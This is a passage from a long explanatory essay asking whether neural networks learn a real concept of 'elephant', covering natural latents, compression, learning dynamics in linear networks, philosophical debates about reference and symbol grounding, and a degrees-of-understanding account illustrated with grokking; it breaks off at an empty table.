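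Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, a technical paper with the same title, give conditions under which two learners must share a summary. The informal essay illustrates the conditions with dogs, and elephants work the same way. Take two large groups of randomly chosen elephants, A and B, and let Λ (lambda) be a summary of what elephants are generally like. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

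mediation: P(A, B | Λ) = P(A | Λ) × P(B | Λ)

redundancy: H(Λ | A) = 0 and H(Λ | B) = 0

Mediation means that, given Λ, group A provides no further information about group B. Redundancy means that either group alone is enough to work out Λ. H is the entropy, or remaining uncertainty, in bits. The groups have to be large because a single elephant may have lost its tusks or a leg. In practice, the conditions hold only approximately.

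Suppose two learners, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about A and B, and each has a summary that satisfies mediation. If Alice's also satisfies redundancy, Bob's must determine it. Alice's summary can be worked out from A alone or from B alone, so it is part of what A and B have in common. Bob's summary accounts for everything A and B have in common, so it contains hers. If mediation fails by ε₁ bits and redundancy by ε₂, at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Alice's summary remain once Bob's is known.

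Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only natural latents come with this guarantee. In their proof, Bob may use the whole of group A, in full detail, as his "summary". Alice's summary can then be recovered from Bob's, but Bob has only a long list of elephants and no separate representation of what elephants are like. The theorem therefore guarantees that the learner has the information, but not that it has organised the information into a concept. Wentworth and Lorell expect learners with limited capacity to keep only the shared part, but they offer this as an intuition, not a theorem.

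Natural latents also do not always exist. Three flips of a biased coin have none, because no single flip reveals the bias. Two batches of 500 flips have one, because either batch gives a good estimate of the bias. Similarly, a network that has seen only a few elephants may have no natural latent to learn.

The latest result, from August 2026, concerns summaries that contain random noise as well as useful information. *redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* gives a computer-checked proof that whenever a noisy summary approximately meets the conditions, so does some summary computed directly from the observations, with a total error at most C times as large. An earlier attempt, with C = 9, contained a mistake. The new proof gave C = 1771, and commenters soon reduced this to 96 and extended the result to more than two groups. With C = 96, if a noisy summary has an error of 0.01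 bits, there is a noise-free one with an error of at most 0.96 bits, which is almost the uncertainty of a coin toss. Numerical tests suggest that the true constant is about 2, which would make the guarantee much more useful.

In *Natural Abstractions*, Erik, Leon and Lawrence separate the claim that many systems learn similar abstractions from Wentworth's mathematical description of those abstractions. Evidence of similar abstractions across models would support the first claim without showing that those abstractions are natural latents.

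### Prediction as compression

A related argument starts from the equivalence between predicting text and compressing it. Suppose a sender and a receiver run the same language model. The sender divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible next tokens in proportion to their probabilities, keeps the part that belongs to the actual token, divides that part again for the following token, and so on. The sender then transmits a number that identifies the final interval, and the receiver repeats the divisions to recover the text. A token with probability p adds about −log₂ p bits to the message.

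After "The elephant picked up the branch with its", a model that gives "trunk" a probability of 1/2 needs one bit to encode that word, while a model that gives it 1/16,384 needs 14. The training loss is the sum of these bits over a text, apart from the choice of logarithm. *Test-Time Steering for Lossless Text Compression via Weighted Product of Experts* (2025) states that the expected length of a whole encoded message exceeds the cross-entropy by at most two bits.

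*Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) demonstrated that language models are general-purpose compressors. According to *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (2024), the 2023 paper and Jack Rae both argue that the ability to compress is closely related to the ability to generalise, and Ilya Sutskever has used compression to explain why learning without labels works. Applied to elephants, the argument is that text about them has many regularities with a common source, and that a learner that represents this source can encode them more briefly than one that stores each regularity separately.

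The number of tasks also affects which solution is shorter to describe. Suppose a separate proxy for each question about elephants takes 1,000 bits to describe, while a shared representation takes 10,000 bits plus 100 for each question. With five questions, the proxies take 5,000 bits and the shared representation takes 10,500. With twenty, the proxies take 20,000 and the shared representation takes 12,000. The shared representation takes fewer bits from the twelfth question onward.

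Unlike the ordinary training loss, this calculation includes the size of the model. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) notes that, strictly speaking, the receiver needs the model's parameters to recover the text, so their length should count too. In ordinary training, only penalties on large weights, limits on model size and the bias towards simple solutions discourage a network from keeping twenty separate proxies.

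Compression requires a model only in a weak sense. *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression* (2026) observes that every lossless compressor implicitly defines a probabilistic model of its source. That includes simple programs that replace repeated strings with shorter codes, and nobody thinks these have a concept of an elephant. The argument therefore needs the further claim that compressing varied text extremely well requires a model of the things the text describes. This is plausible for facts that affect many sentences, such as that elephants are heavy, but less so for facts that rarely affect the text.

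### How a small network learns what elephants and horses share

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) works out exactly how a simple network learns categories that nobody has labelled. Its example uses a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, and the same method applies to this table.

| Property | Elephant | Horse | Oak | Pine |
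|---|---|---|---|---|
| grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| has tusks | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| has a mane | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| has acorns | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| has needles | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The network receives an item and has to output its properties. It has one hidden layer between input and output, and it is linear, so it only multiplies and adds. The loss is half the sum of the squared differences between its outputs and the table, and the word "animal" appears in neither the data nor the loss.

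A singular value decomposition splits the table into modes. Each mode links a pattern across the items to a pattern across the properties, and its singular value s measures how strong the link is. We can find the modes by counting the properties that each pair of items shares. The elephant has three properties and shares two of them with the horse and one with each tree. One pattern gives animals +1 and plants −1. Weighting the elephant's counts by this pattern gives 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3. The same calculation gives 3 for the horse and −3 for each tree, so the result is the original pattern multiplied by 3. The mode's singular value is the square root of that factor, √3.

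| Mode | Elephant | Horse | Oak | Pine | Singular value s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| what all four share | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | √7 ≈ 2.65 |
| animal versus plant | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | √3 ≈ 1.73 |
| elephant versus horse | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| oak versus pine | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The squares of the singular values add up to 12, the number of ones in the table. The distinction between animals and plants accounts for three of the 12, and the distinction between elephants and horses for only one, because more properties separate animals from plants than separate elephants from horses.

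Let a be the strength with which the network has learned a mode so far. It is the product of a weight c into the hidden layer and a weight d out of it, and the mode contributes ½(s − cd)² to the loss. Gradient descent changes c at the rate d(s − a) and d at the rate c(s − a). If the two weights start out small and equal, then:

da/dt = 2a(s − a)

Here t is training time, in units that depend on the learning rate. Growth is slow at first because a is small, then speeds up, and stops when a reaches s. If a₀ is the starting value, the solution is:

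a(t) = s e^(2st) / (e^(2st) − 1 + s/a₀)

The network takes a time of about (1/s) × ln(s/a₀) to learn a mode almost completely. With a₀ = 0.01, this is 2.1 for what all four items share, 3.0 for animal versus plant, and 4.6 for elephant versus horse. The network learns the broad distinction before the fine one. Saxe and colleagues note that children generally do the same. This order depends on the hidden layer. Without one, a single weight carries each mode and grows at the rate s − a, so the network learns all the modes at about the same time.

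To see how the network treats a new property, suppose it learns that elephants have a certain enzyme. Saxe and colleagues model this by leaving the existing weights alone and training only new connections from the hidden layer to the new property. If h is an item's pattern of activity in the hidden layer, the network's prediction for the horse is:

(h_elephant · h_horse) / (h_elephant · h_elephant)

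The network extends the property to other items according to how similar its internal representations of them are to its representation of the elephant. The table shows the result when the network learns about the enzyme at different stages of training.

| Training time | Animal versus plant learned | Elephant versus horse learned | Enzyme predicted for horse | Enzyme predicted for oak | Tusks predicted for horse |
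|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 7% | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 86% | 36% | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| end | 100% | 100% | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0 |

At first, the network attributes the enzyme to almost everything. Later, it attributes it more strongly to the horse than to the trees, although no label grouped elephants with horses. For a while, it also tends to attribute tusks to horses, because it has learned which features animals have but not yet which animal has which feature. Saxe and colleagues compare such errors to young children's belief that worms have bones.

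Similar categories emerge from real language. In *Structured Semantic Knowledge Can Emerge Automatically from Predicting Word Sequences*, three kinds of network trained on more than five million words of speech to children all learned complex relationships of meaning among 720 test words. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) traces the hierarchy of concepts in language models to word co-occurrence.

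The theory shows that training on a loss can produce a category that no label mentions, and that the category can support a limited form of inference. It doesn't show that the network could reason from a fact about all mammals to one about elephants, because the network extends properties by similarity and cannot represent "all". Saxe and colleagues list working out causes and assigning things to roles in events among the abilities their linear network cannot capture. The network also receives each item already identified, so it skips recognition, the stage at which perceptual proxies arise.

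Success at the task also doesn't always determine how a network represents the items. Saxe and colleagues prove that two networks that solve the task with the smallest possible weights have the same similarity structure. But networks that start from large random weights can learn the same table perfectly and still differ in which items they represent as similar.

### Whether the result would be a human concept

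Critics object that the categories that predict best may not be the ones people use. "Elephant" does not follow ancestry neatly, since Asian elephants are more closely related to mammoths than to African elephants. A system that predicted DNA would therefore have good reason to include mammoths. People's concepts also vary with their tools and aims. In the published discussion of *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, one commenter describes traditional Polynesian navigators, who steer by imagining how a third island moves against the stars. Western anthropologists mistook this island for an emergency refuge, and the navigators struggled to understand maps drawn from above.

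Another commenter explains the variation in terms of compression. What you value doesn't affect the best way to compress something unless you have to discard some of the information. A network with limited room has to discard some, and its loss function determines what. For example, a system that directs traffic through a nature reserve could do well with one category, "large slow animal", for both elephants and rhinoceroses.

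Wentworth replies that different people may use different natural abstractions, but that these are separate, with no continuous range between them. People who have never met snow lack the concept, but once they acquire it, their concept will not be slightly different from everyone else's. On this view, a network could lack the concept of an elephant altogether, but could not have a slightly different one. Whether abstractions are separate in this way is an open empirical question.

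There is a simpler reply for language models. Even if human categories are not the best way to divide up nature, they are an excellent guide to what people write. The same discussion gives the example of captions, where predicting the English caption of a picture rewards a system for learning English categories. This helps explain how a model could acquire a human concept, but it does not support the claim that the physical world alone would lead it there, since a network that learned only from cameras would not have this guidance.

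The argument also relies on simplicity, but what is simple for a network may not be simple for people. The faint pixel patterns that Ilyas and colleagues studied are easy for a classifier to use and invisible to the eye. Defenders of broad training can answer that these patterns don't help a network continue a story, so a network trained on broader tasks needs something else as well. But the patterns still help with naming, and a large network can learn both. Broad training may therefore add a concept without removing the patterns, which could still determine the network's answer when the concept would give a different one.

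Some properties, finally, have so little effect on the loss that training may never teach them. Saxe and colleagues calculate when this happens for a category hidden among unrelated items and properties. Suppose that K₁ items out of N₁ belong to the category and K₂ properties out of N₂ are typical of it. Members have each typical property with probability p, and all other combinations occur with probability q. The category's coherence is:

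C = [(p − q)² / (q(1 − q))] × K₁K₂ / √(N₁N₂)

If a category's coherence, C, is 1 or less, the network doesn't learn the category. For example, with 1,000 items, 1,600 properties and a first factor of 1, a category of 40 items and 40 properties has a coherence of 1.26, so the network learns it. A category of 30 items and 30 properties has a coherence of only 0.71, and more training on the same data will not help.

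A small hidden layer can have the same effect. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* notes that a network with fewer hidden units than modes learns only the strongest ones. With two hidden units, the network in the elephant example would learn what all four items share and how animals differ from plants, but it would never learn to tell an elephant from a horse.

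More varied data can make neglected properties useful for lowering the loss. Representing what makes something an elephant, apart from its looks, helps a language model predict some text, but the benefit may be small. If this knowledge reduces the loss by five bits on one token in a million, it lowers the average loss by only 0.000005 bits per token.

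## The view that correct outputs do not make a state mean "elephant"

Suppose training taught a network everything about elephants that could lower its loss, so that it never misnamed one or gave a false answer about them. Some philosophers would still deny that anything inside the network means "elephant". Their objection concerns reference, the relation between a word or internal state and the things it is about. If reference depends on a state's connection to elephants, higher scores can't establish whether the state refers to them.

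### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle made the best-known argument of this kind in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), where he attacked the idea that a computer with the right program literally understands. He called this idea "strong AI", in contrast to "weak AI", the view that computers only simulate thought (*Chinese Room Argument*, Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

Searle imagines being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which look to him like meaningless squiggles. He follows rules in English for choosing which characters to send out, based only on the shapes of the characters that come in. People outside read the incoming characters as questions and his replies as good answers. If someone asked in Chinese whether elephants eat meat, he could answer correctly without knowing that the question was about an animal. He does what a computer does when it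 runs a program, so Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding. The same argument applies to neural networks, because a person could also do all of a network's multiplications by hand.

According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a larger system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, and he still wouldn't understand a word. Others proposed connecting the room to cameras. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) summarises Searle's answer as being that the cameras' signals would supply "just more Chinese". The paper takes the argument as a challenge to explain how a system can understand Chinese when its central symbol manipulator does not. This seems fair. A whole can have abilities that its parts lack, so the man's ignorance doesn't prove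 that the system understands nothing. But the systems reply doesn't explain what would make any of the system's states mean "elephant".

### Symbols that lead only to other symbols

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the meaning of a system's symbols could belong to the system itself, and not be "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He compared the problem to learning Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. A learner who looks up the word for "elephant" finds the Chinese words for "large", "grey" and "trunk", and looking those up leads only to more Chinese words.

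Harnad's solution was to connect symbols to the senses. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, describe the two kinds of representation he thought this required. Iconic representations preserve the shape of what reaches the senses, and categorical representations pick out the features that distinguish one category from another. Harnad expected neural networks to supply both. On this proposal, an image classifier could help give the word "elephant" its meaning by linking it to a learned detector.

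Coelho Mollo and Millière object that this only connects one representation to another. It leaves open what makes the detector's states about elephants rather than about patterns of light on a camera sensor. In an early version of their paper, they imagine a "sensorigraph", a brain implant that records everything a person senses and does. A network trained to predict the recordings of many zookeepers would connect the word "elephant" with the animal's look and sound. But it would have received only records of other people's contact with elephants, as a language model does. If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, adding pictures to a model's training does not by itself solve Harnad's problem.

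### The octopus on the telegraph line

In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller adapted the argument to language models. Two English speakers, stranded on neighbouring islands, send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and answers both people itself. It has never seen a coconut or a tree, so its messages seem to have meaning only for the people who read them. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, and argue that nobody could work out those intentions from the words alone.

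They also predicted that the islanders would eventually detect the octopus, for example when one of them asked it how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that language models often answer such questions plausibly, so they retell the story with an octopus that the islanders may never detect. Their version drops the prediction about behaviour and keeps only the intuition that the octopus's messages mean nothing.

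*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that language models circumvent the grounding problem. They process only numbers that stand for tokens, but those numbers encode text that people wrote and already understood. On this account, correct output is evidence that the writers had contact with elephants, not that the model did.

### Elephants and boulders at dusk

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in 1987 that causes alone do not fix what a state represents, as *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) notes. His reason, known as the disjunction problem, is an objection to the simplest account of how a connection to elephants could give a state its meaning, which is that a state means whatever causes it.

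An internal state might become active 1,000 times, 970 times because of an elephant and 30 times because of a grey boulder at dusk. If the state means whatever causes it, then it means "elephant or grey boulder at dusk" and was right every time, even though we would like to say that it means "elephant" and was wrong 30 times. Any further mistake could be added to the meaning in the same way, so the state could never be wrong. A state that can't be wrong doesn't represent anything as being an elephant. Choosing the meaning that best fits the state's activity doesn't help, because a meaning that includes the mistakes always fits at least as well.

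Fred Dretske's early answer was that whatever causes a state during a learning period fixes its meaning. If only elephants activated the state while a teacher was correcting the learner, then it means "elephant", and later activations by boulders are errors. Fodor replied that a boulder at dusk would also have activated the state during the learning period if the learner had come across one. The same reply applies to a neural network. Its training set may happen to contain no photographs of boulders at dusk, but the network would have responded to them as it did to elephants.

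Fodor's own solution compares how the state is causally connected to elephants and to boulders. Boulders activate the state only because they look like elephants, so if elephants stopped activating it, boulders would stop too, but elephants would still activate it if boulders didn't. The state therefore means "elephant", because the boulder connection depends on the elephant connection and not the other way round. This solution is harder to apply to a network that has learned a perceptual proxy. If the state responds to rough grey surfaces, elephants and boulders both activate it through their surfaces, and neither connection clearly depends on the other.

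### The frog and the fly

Another solution, which Dretske, Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed in different ways, relies on biological function. Its standard example is a frog that flicks out its tongue at any small, dark, moving thing it sees. In a pond this is usually a fly, but in a laboratory the frog will also snap at a moving dot. Certain cells in its visual system fire in both cases, so what causes them to fire can't alone show that their response to the dot is a mistake.

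A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because past hearts helped animals survive and reproduce by pumping. A failing heart still has that function but performs it badly. Similarly, frogs have these cells today because the cells' firing helped earlier frogs catch food. When a dot makes the cells fire, they fail to do what selection preserved them for, and the frog misrepresents the dot. A state can even be wrong most of the time. As Coelho Mollo and Millière point out, an animal may do well to raise many false alarms about predators, because missing one predator could be fatal.

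If a state has a function, it can be in error, but its function doesn't always determine what counts as an error. Flies, food and small dark moving things nearly always went together in the ponds where frogs evolved. Millikan thinks that what a frog's visual cells represent depends on what the rest of the frog needs from their signal. Snapping and digesting help the frog only if it has caught food, so the cells represent something like "frog food". Neander thinks that the cells represent what the visual system was selected to respond to, a small dark moving thing. On her view, a frog that snaps at a dot wastes its effort, but its visual cells have misrepresented nothing. Dretske's later work gave a larger role to learning, in which a state comes to control an animal's behaviour because of what it indicates. Fodor objected that selection favours the same frogs whether we describe what they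 snap at as food or as small dark moving things.

### What a loss selects for

Training also selects, but for lower loss instead of survival. Suppose training leaves a classifier with an internal state that raises the probability of "elephant". The table lists three functions the state might have and shows whether each would make its activation for a given object right or wrong.

| Possible function of the state | Living elephant | Smooth bronze statue that annotators label "elephant" | Rough grey boulder at dusk |
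|---|---|---|---|
| detect elephants | right | wrong | wrong |
| detect pictures that annotators label "elephant" | right | right | wrong |
| detect rough grey surfaces | right | wrong | right |

If the training set contains the bronze statue labelled "elephant", the loss is lower when the state is active for the statue, so training favours the second function over the first. A boulder labelled "rock" would count against the third. Whenever the labels and the animals disagree in the training set, the loss is calculated from the labels. Without such pictures, training does not decide between the functions. The frog example raises the same difficulty, which is related to the complaint that labels teach a learner what people call a tree rather than what a tree is.

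A defender of the first function could reply, in the spirit of Millikan, that the labels were worth matching only because annotators were good at recognising elephants. But a classifier's training depends only on matching the labels, unlike a frog's survival, which depends on eating real food. Given the same pictures and labels, gradient descent would change the weights in exactly the same way even if every "elephant" in the pictures had been a lifelike robot.

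A better reason for choosing the first function is the purpose of the people who build classifiers. They keep a classifier that finds elephants and replace one that doesn't, much as people replace smoke alarms that don't detect smoke. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that such choices may count as selection in AI systems as much as in other artefacts. The state could then have the function of detecting elephants, but that function would come from its designers and users, not from the loss.

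### The vector grounding problem

Harnad's problem concerned symbols, but neural networks compute with vectors, which are lists of numbers. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore call the modern version the vector grounding problem. They point out that researchers use "grounding" for a representation's links to several things, including sensory states, other words, a database and the shared understanding of two speakers. They argue that only referential grounding, a link to the thing represented, can solve the problem. A state has such a link if it carries information about the thing and evolution, learning or training selected it for carrying that information.

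They think language models meet the first condition through the people who wrote their training text. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because others have told them about it. Similarly, text carries information about elephants from people who have seen them to a model.

The second condition is harder to meet. Predicting the next token is a task about text, and a model can succeed or fail at it whatever elephants are like. But developers usually train a chatbot further on people's preferences between answers. In one method, direct preference optimisation, a rater compares two answers, and training makes the preferred one more probable and the other less so. Suppose the question is how long an elephant's pregnancy lasts, and the rater prefers "22 months" to "12 months" because it is true. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, training then selects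 internal states that carry information about elephants because this information helps the model give true answers. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) likewise argues that this kind of training tends to remove inappropriate answers because of what they mean, while training to predict text only makes a model produce probable continuations.

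The objection about labelled pictures seems to apply to this argument too. Raters reward answers they believe, so if they all believed that an elephant's pregnancy lasts 12 months, training would favour that false answer. It is then unclear whether the state's function is to track facts about elephants or only what raters accept. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that such worries about exact content are misguided if we treat theories of representation as scientific explanations. This will probably not satisfy readers who take Fodor's problem seriously. The objection is weaker when the result of an action determines success. In a 2026 restatement of their argument, Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss robot models whose training links perception, action and success. A robot that learned by delivering hay to elephants would fail if it delivered the hay to a boulder, even if everyone had called the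 boulder an elephant.

They also suggest, more tentatively, that predicting text may sometimes be enough. Researchers trained a model, Othello-GPT, only on written records of moves in the board game Othello. They found patterns in its activity that recorded whether each square was empty or held the current player's or the opponent's piece. When they changed a square from "yours" to "mine" inside the model, its predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. Training apparently selected these patterns because they tracked the state of the game. But Othello has a small board and strict rules, so the argument is much weaker for ordinary text about elephants.

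Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that the states of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with their captions, refer to anything in the world, because its loss rewards only correct matches. This is so even though CLIP has processed photographs of elephants. They think the states of a chatbot trained only on text, and then rated for truth, are more likely to refer. The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod finds it odd that this rating, a relatively marginal stage of training, should decide whether a model's states are about anything, since models are already impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that the rating can give a model's states a function even if it doesn't explain the model's abilities.

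An imaginary "Swamp LLM" illustrates the difference between ability and meaning. It is an untrained model whose random starting weights happen to be identical to those of a trained model. The two models give the same outputs for every input, but on this view only the trained one has states that refer to elephants, because only it has the right history. If so, no test of a network's behaviour, or even of its weights, could show whether it refers to elephants. Someone who wants to know how a system will perform can reasonably ignore reference in this sense.

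Critics question both the solution and its importance. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but argues that the problem remains unsolved, because grounding happens in the encounter between living organisms and the world. Harnad accepts that people can get meaning from other people's words, but only if they have already grounded enough words in direct experience. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what reference achieves if it is not evidence of understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière deliberately make no claim about understanding. They also allow that a model's states may have "alien" contents, which track features of the world that matter for its training but match no human concept. A state could therefore refer to something real without meaning "elephant".

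### Borrowing reference from other speakers

According to a different argument, language models' words could refer even if nothing inside the models has the right function. The philosopher Hilary Putnam observed that many people know nothing that distinguishes an elm from a beech. If such a person points at an elm and says "This is a beech", the statement is false, so their word "beech" still means beeches. It has that meaning because the community has long used the word for those trees, and because ordinary speakers defer to experts who can tell elms and beeches apart.

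Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply this idea to language models. They imagine Luke, who has read just one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which credits Peano with a result Kurt Gödel proved. When Luke repeats the claim, he says something false about Peano, even though his only substantive belief about Peano is wrong. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in sand, their marks would refer to no one. Luke differs from the ants because he belongs to a community whose use of "Peano" traces back to the man. A language model's training text has the same kind of history, so the model's lack of contact with Peano, or with elephants, doesn't by itself prevent its words from referring.

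It is harder to say whether the model belongs to that community. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that, according to Saul Kripke, a speaker who borrows a word's reference must intend to use the word as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen agree that some such requirement is plausible, but they think it can't demand much, because young children refer to things without explicit thoughts about language or communities. They leave open whether a model can have even an implicit intention of this kind. They also mention an argument by Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald that models' words refer without the models belonging to the community, because the models are sensitive to whether their training text is intelligible.

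Even if the argument succeeds, it does not show that a model has the concept of an elephant. Luke can refer to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him, and a model could refer to elephants while failing every test of recognition and inference. The argument also gives little reason to think that a picture classifier's "elephant" output refers to elephants, because the classifier learns no language. The output is a numbered position in a list that people have labelled "elephant".

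### Arguments that would also apply to brains

Some of these arguments would also imply that people don't understand anything. A person's brain has contact with elephants only through electrical signals from the eyes and other senses. If a camera's signals are just more symbols, the optic nerve's signals seem to be symbols too. A single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain doesn't understand Chinese either. Searle replied that brains produce understanding through their causal powers, and that any machine that understands must have equal powers. His reply exempts brains but leaves open what these powers are and how to tell whether a machine has them.

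Fodor raised the disjunction problem as a problem about minds in general, including human ones. A person who mistakes a boulder for an elephant at dusk has made an error, and a theory of meaning has to explain why it is an error. Evolution can't fully explain this, since people whose ancestors never met an elephant can still learn the concept. Children learn the word partly from adults' corrections, which could contain mistakes just as training labels can. But children can also meet elephants, act on what they see and discover their mistakes without a teacher. A classifier trained once on a fixed set of photographs can't do this, though a robot that learns from the results of its actions might.

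The Swamp LLM has a human counterpart in Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact physical copy of a person that he imagined being produced when lightning strikes a swamp. Theories based on history imply that Swampman's states would have no settled content at first, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* reports that the philosopher Nicholas Shea accepts this consequence. Anyone who finds it absurd has the same reason to doubt what these theories imply about the Swamp LLM.

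The octopus argument does not apply to ordinary people, because they have contact with the things they talk about. Mandelkern and Linzen therefore imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only through text on a screen that responds to his brainwaves. He becomes a competent writer and sends messages such as "Get me out of here!" They expect most people to agree that Izzy's words refer to things outside the chamber. If his words do refer to such things, isolation from elephants is not enough to stop a language model's words from referring to elephants. A critic would have to point to something Izzy has and the model lacks, such as an intention to talk about them.

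## The view that trained networks understand in fragments

A middle position holds that understanding comes in degrees, and that trained networks have a real but patchy form of it. The arguments so far mostly treat the concept of an elephant as something a network either has or lacks. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, starts from two common reactions to these systems and considers both partly right. Some of the systems' successes are hard to explain unless they understand something, but they also fail in ways that are hard to explain if they do.

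Freeborn grants that a neural network is a curve fitter. The mathematician John von Neumann reportedly joked that he could fit an elephant with four parameters and make it wiggle its trunk with five, meaning that a good fit proves little by itself. Freeborn asks when a fitted curve also captures something real.

### Three conditions for understanding

On Freeborn's account, a system understands a property of something if it has an internal model that tracks real regularities in the thing, stable links connect the model to the thing, and the system can use the model to predict the property reliably. Memorising the answers doesn't count. The account treats each property separately, so a system might understand what elephants look like but not what they eat.

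Freeborn takes the idea of a real regularity from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. For Dennett, a pattern in some data is real if a description of the data can be shorter than a complete list and can support predictions that are clearly better than chance. If D is the data, H is a rule and L is a length in bits, the rule shortens the description when:

L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D)

In the earlier training set of 500 elephant pictures and 500 others, grey wrinkled skin gave the right answer for all but 15. Listing the labels one by one takes 1,000 bits. If describing the skin rule takes 200 bits and identifying the 15 exceptions takes about 110 more, the total is about 310. So even a shortcut can compress the labels very well.

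For this reason, Freeborn also requires the regularity to belong to the thing itself and not just to one collection of examples. He proposes a test. Let ω be a situation, π a change that should make no difference to the property, and p̂ the system's prediction. Then, for every such change:

p̂(ω) ≈ p̂(π(ω))

If the property is whether an elephant is present, moving the animal from a savannah to a snowy field should not change the answer. A system understands more if it compresses more and gives the same answer across a wider range of such changes. People have to decide which changes are irrelevant, and that depends on the property.

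The stable links, which Freeborn calls bridge principles, include the camera that turns light into pixels and the list that pairs an output with the word "elephant". He counts them as part of the system if they are fixed before use and run automatically. He therefore attributes understanding to the whole working system, not to the network alone. He does not try to answer Searle or Fodor. He assumes that physical states can be about things because of the roles they play in prediction and action, and leaves the details to theories of reference. Someone who rejects that assumption will see no understanding even in a system that meets all three conditions.

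### From memorised sums to a general method

One of Freeborn's examples shows a network moving from memorisation to understanding. The task is addition modulo 113, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 55 + 71 = 126, which leaves 13. Freeborn trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 60% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers from 0 to 112. It soon answered nearly all the training pairs correctly but did badly on the rest. Much later in training, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose sharply to almost 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

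Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain the method that a similar network had learned, using an analysis by Neel Nanda and colleagues. The network treats each number as a turn around a circle with 113 steps. Turning 55 steps and then 71 more completes the circle once and ends at step 13. To choose an answer c to a + b, the network in effect adds up scores from several circles that turn at different speeds k:

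score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

The network needs several speeds because a slow circle barely separates neighbouring answers, while a fast one gives high scores to some distant wrong answers. The table shows this for 55 + 71 at speeds 1 and 20. Nanda's network used five speeds.

| Candidate answer | Score at speed 1 | Score at speed 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
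| 14 | 0.998 | 0.443 | 1.441 |
| 30 | 0.586 | 0.998 | 1.584 |

Freeborn found signs of the same kind of solution in his own network, whose scores depended on the two numbers mainly through a few such frequencies. The solution meets his conditions because one compact rule, which matches the structure of the task, produces the answers for pairs that were not in the training data.

Both networks learned this rule with a penalty on large weights, and Freeborn reports that without the penalty such a network keeps memorising indefinitely. Nanda and colleagues disabled different parts of their network at various stages of training and found that the general method had formed before accuracy on unseen pairs jumped, and that the jump came as the penalty removed the memorised answers. For a time, then, the network contained both a general method and memorised sums.

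### How such understanding falls short of science

Freeborn compares what networks learn with an ideal of scientific understanding. Under this ideal, an account derives what we observe from something more basic, uses terms that people can inspect, and covers many cases with a few principles. He argues that trained networks usually fall short on all three, and calls this the fractured understanding hypothesis.

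Networks seldom derive one regularity from a deeper one. Many divide the possible inputs into regions and apply a different linear formula in each, so they can fit the data closely without finding a general law. A biologist can explain that elephants have thick legs because an animal's weight grows faster with height than the strength of its legs does. A network could reliably associate elephants with thick legs without representing any such reason.

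The quantities inside a network also tend to differ from those people would use to describe the subject. Othello-GPT, for instance, represented squares as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. Researchers found a simple translation in that case, but without one, a network may track something real that nobody can easily read, check or correct.

The last shortfall is weak unification. Newton's laws cover both cannonballs and planets, so evidence about one supports what the laws imply about the other. In a patchwork, each part is supported only by its own examples. A model might have learned separately that elephants in photographs are large and that the word "elephant" goes with "heavy". Correcting one association would then leave the other unchanged. Another example would be a model that defines a concept correctly but misapplies it.

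Freeborn argues that the patchwork persists because, once a patchy solution has lowered the loss, training puts little pressure on the network to replace it. Others explain networks' reliance on easy cues in much the same way. But Freeborn's explanation also allows for exceptions, such as the network that learned to add.

### Three tiers and a mix of mechanisms

Beckmann and Queloz also think that models understand to some extent, but they distinguish three tiers of understanding by what a model connects. They base the tiers on studies of the inner workings of language models. The last column of the table applies each tier to elephants.

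| Tier | What the model connects | Main example | What it would mean for elephants |
|---|---|---|---|
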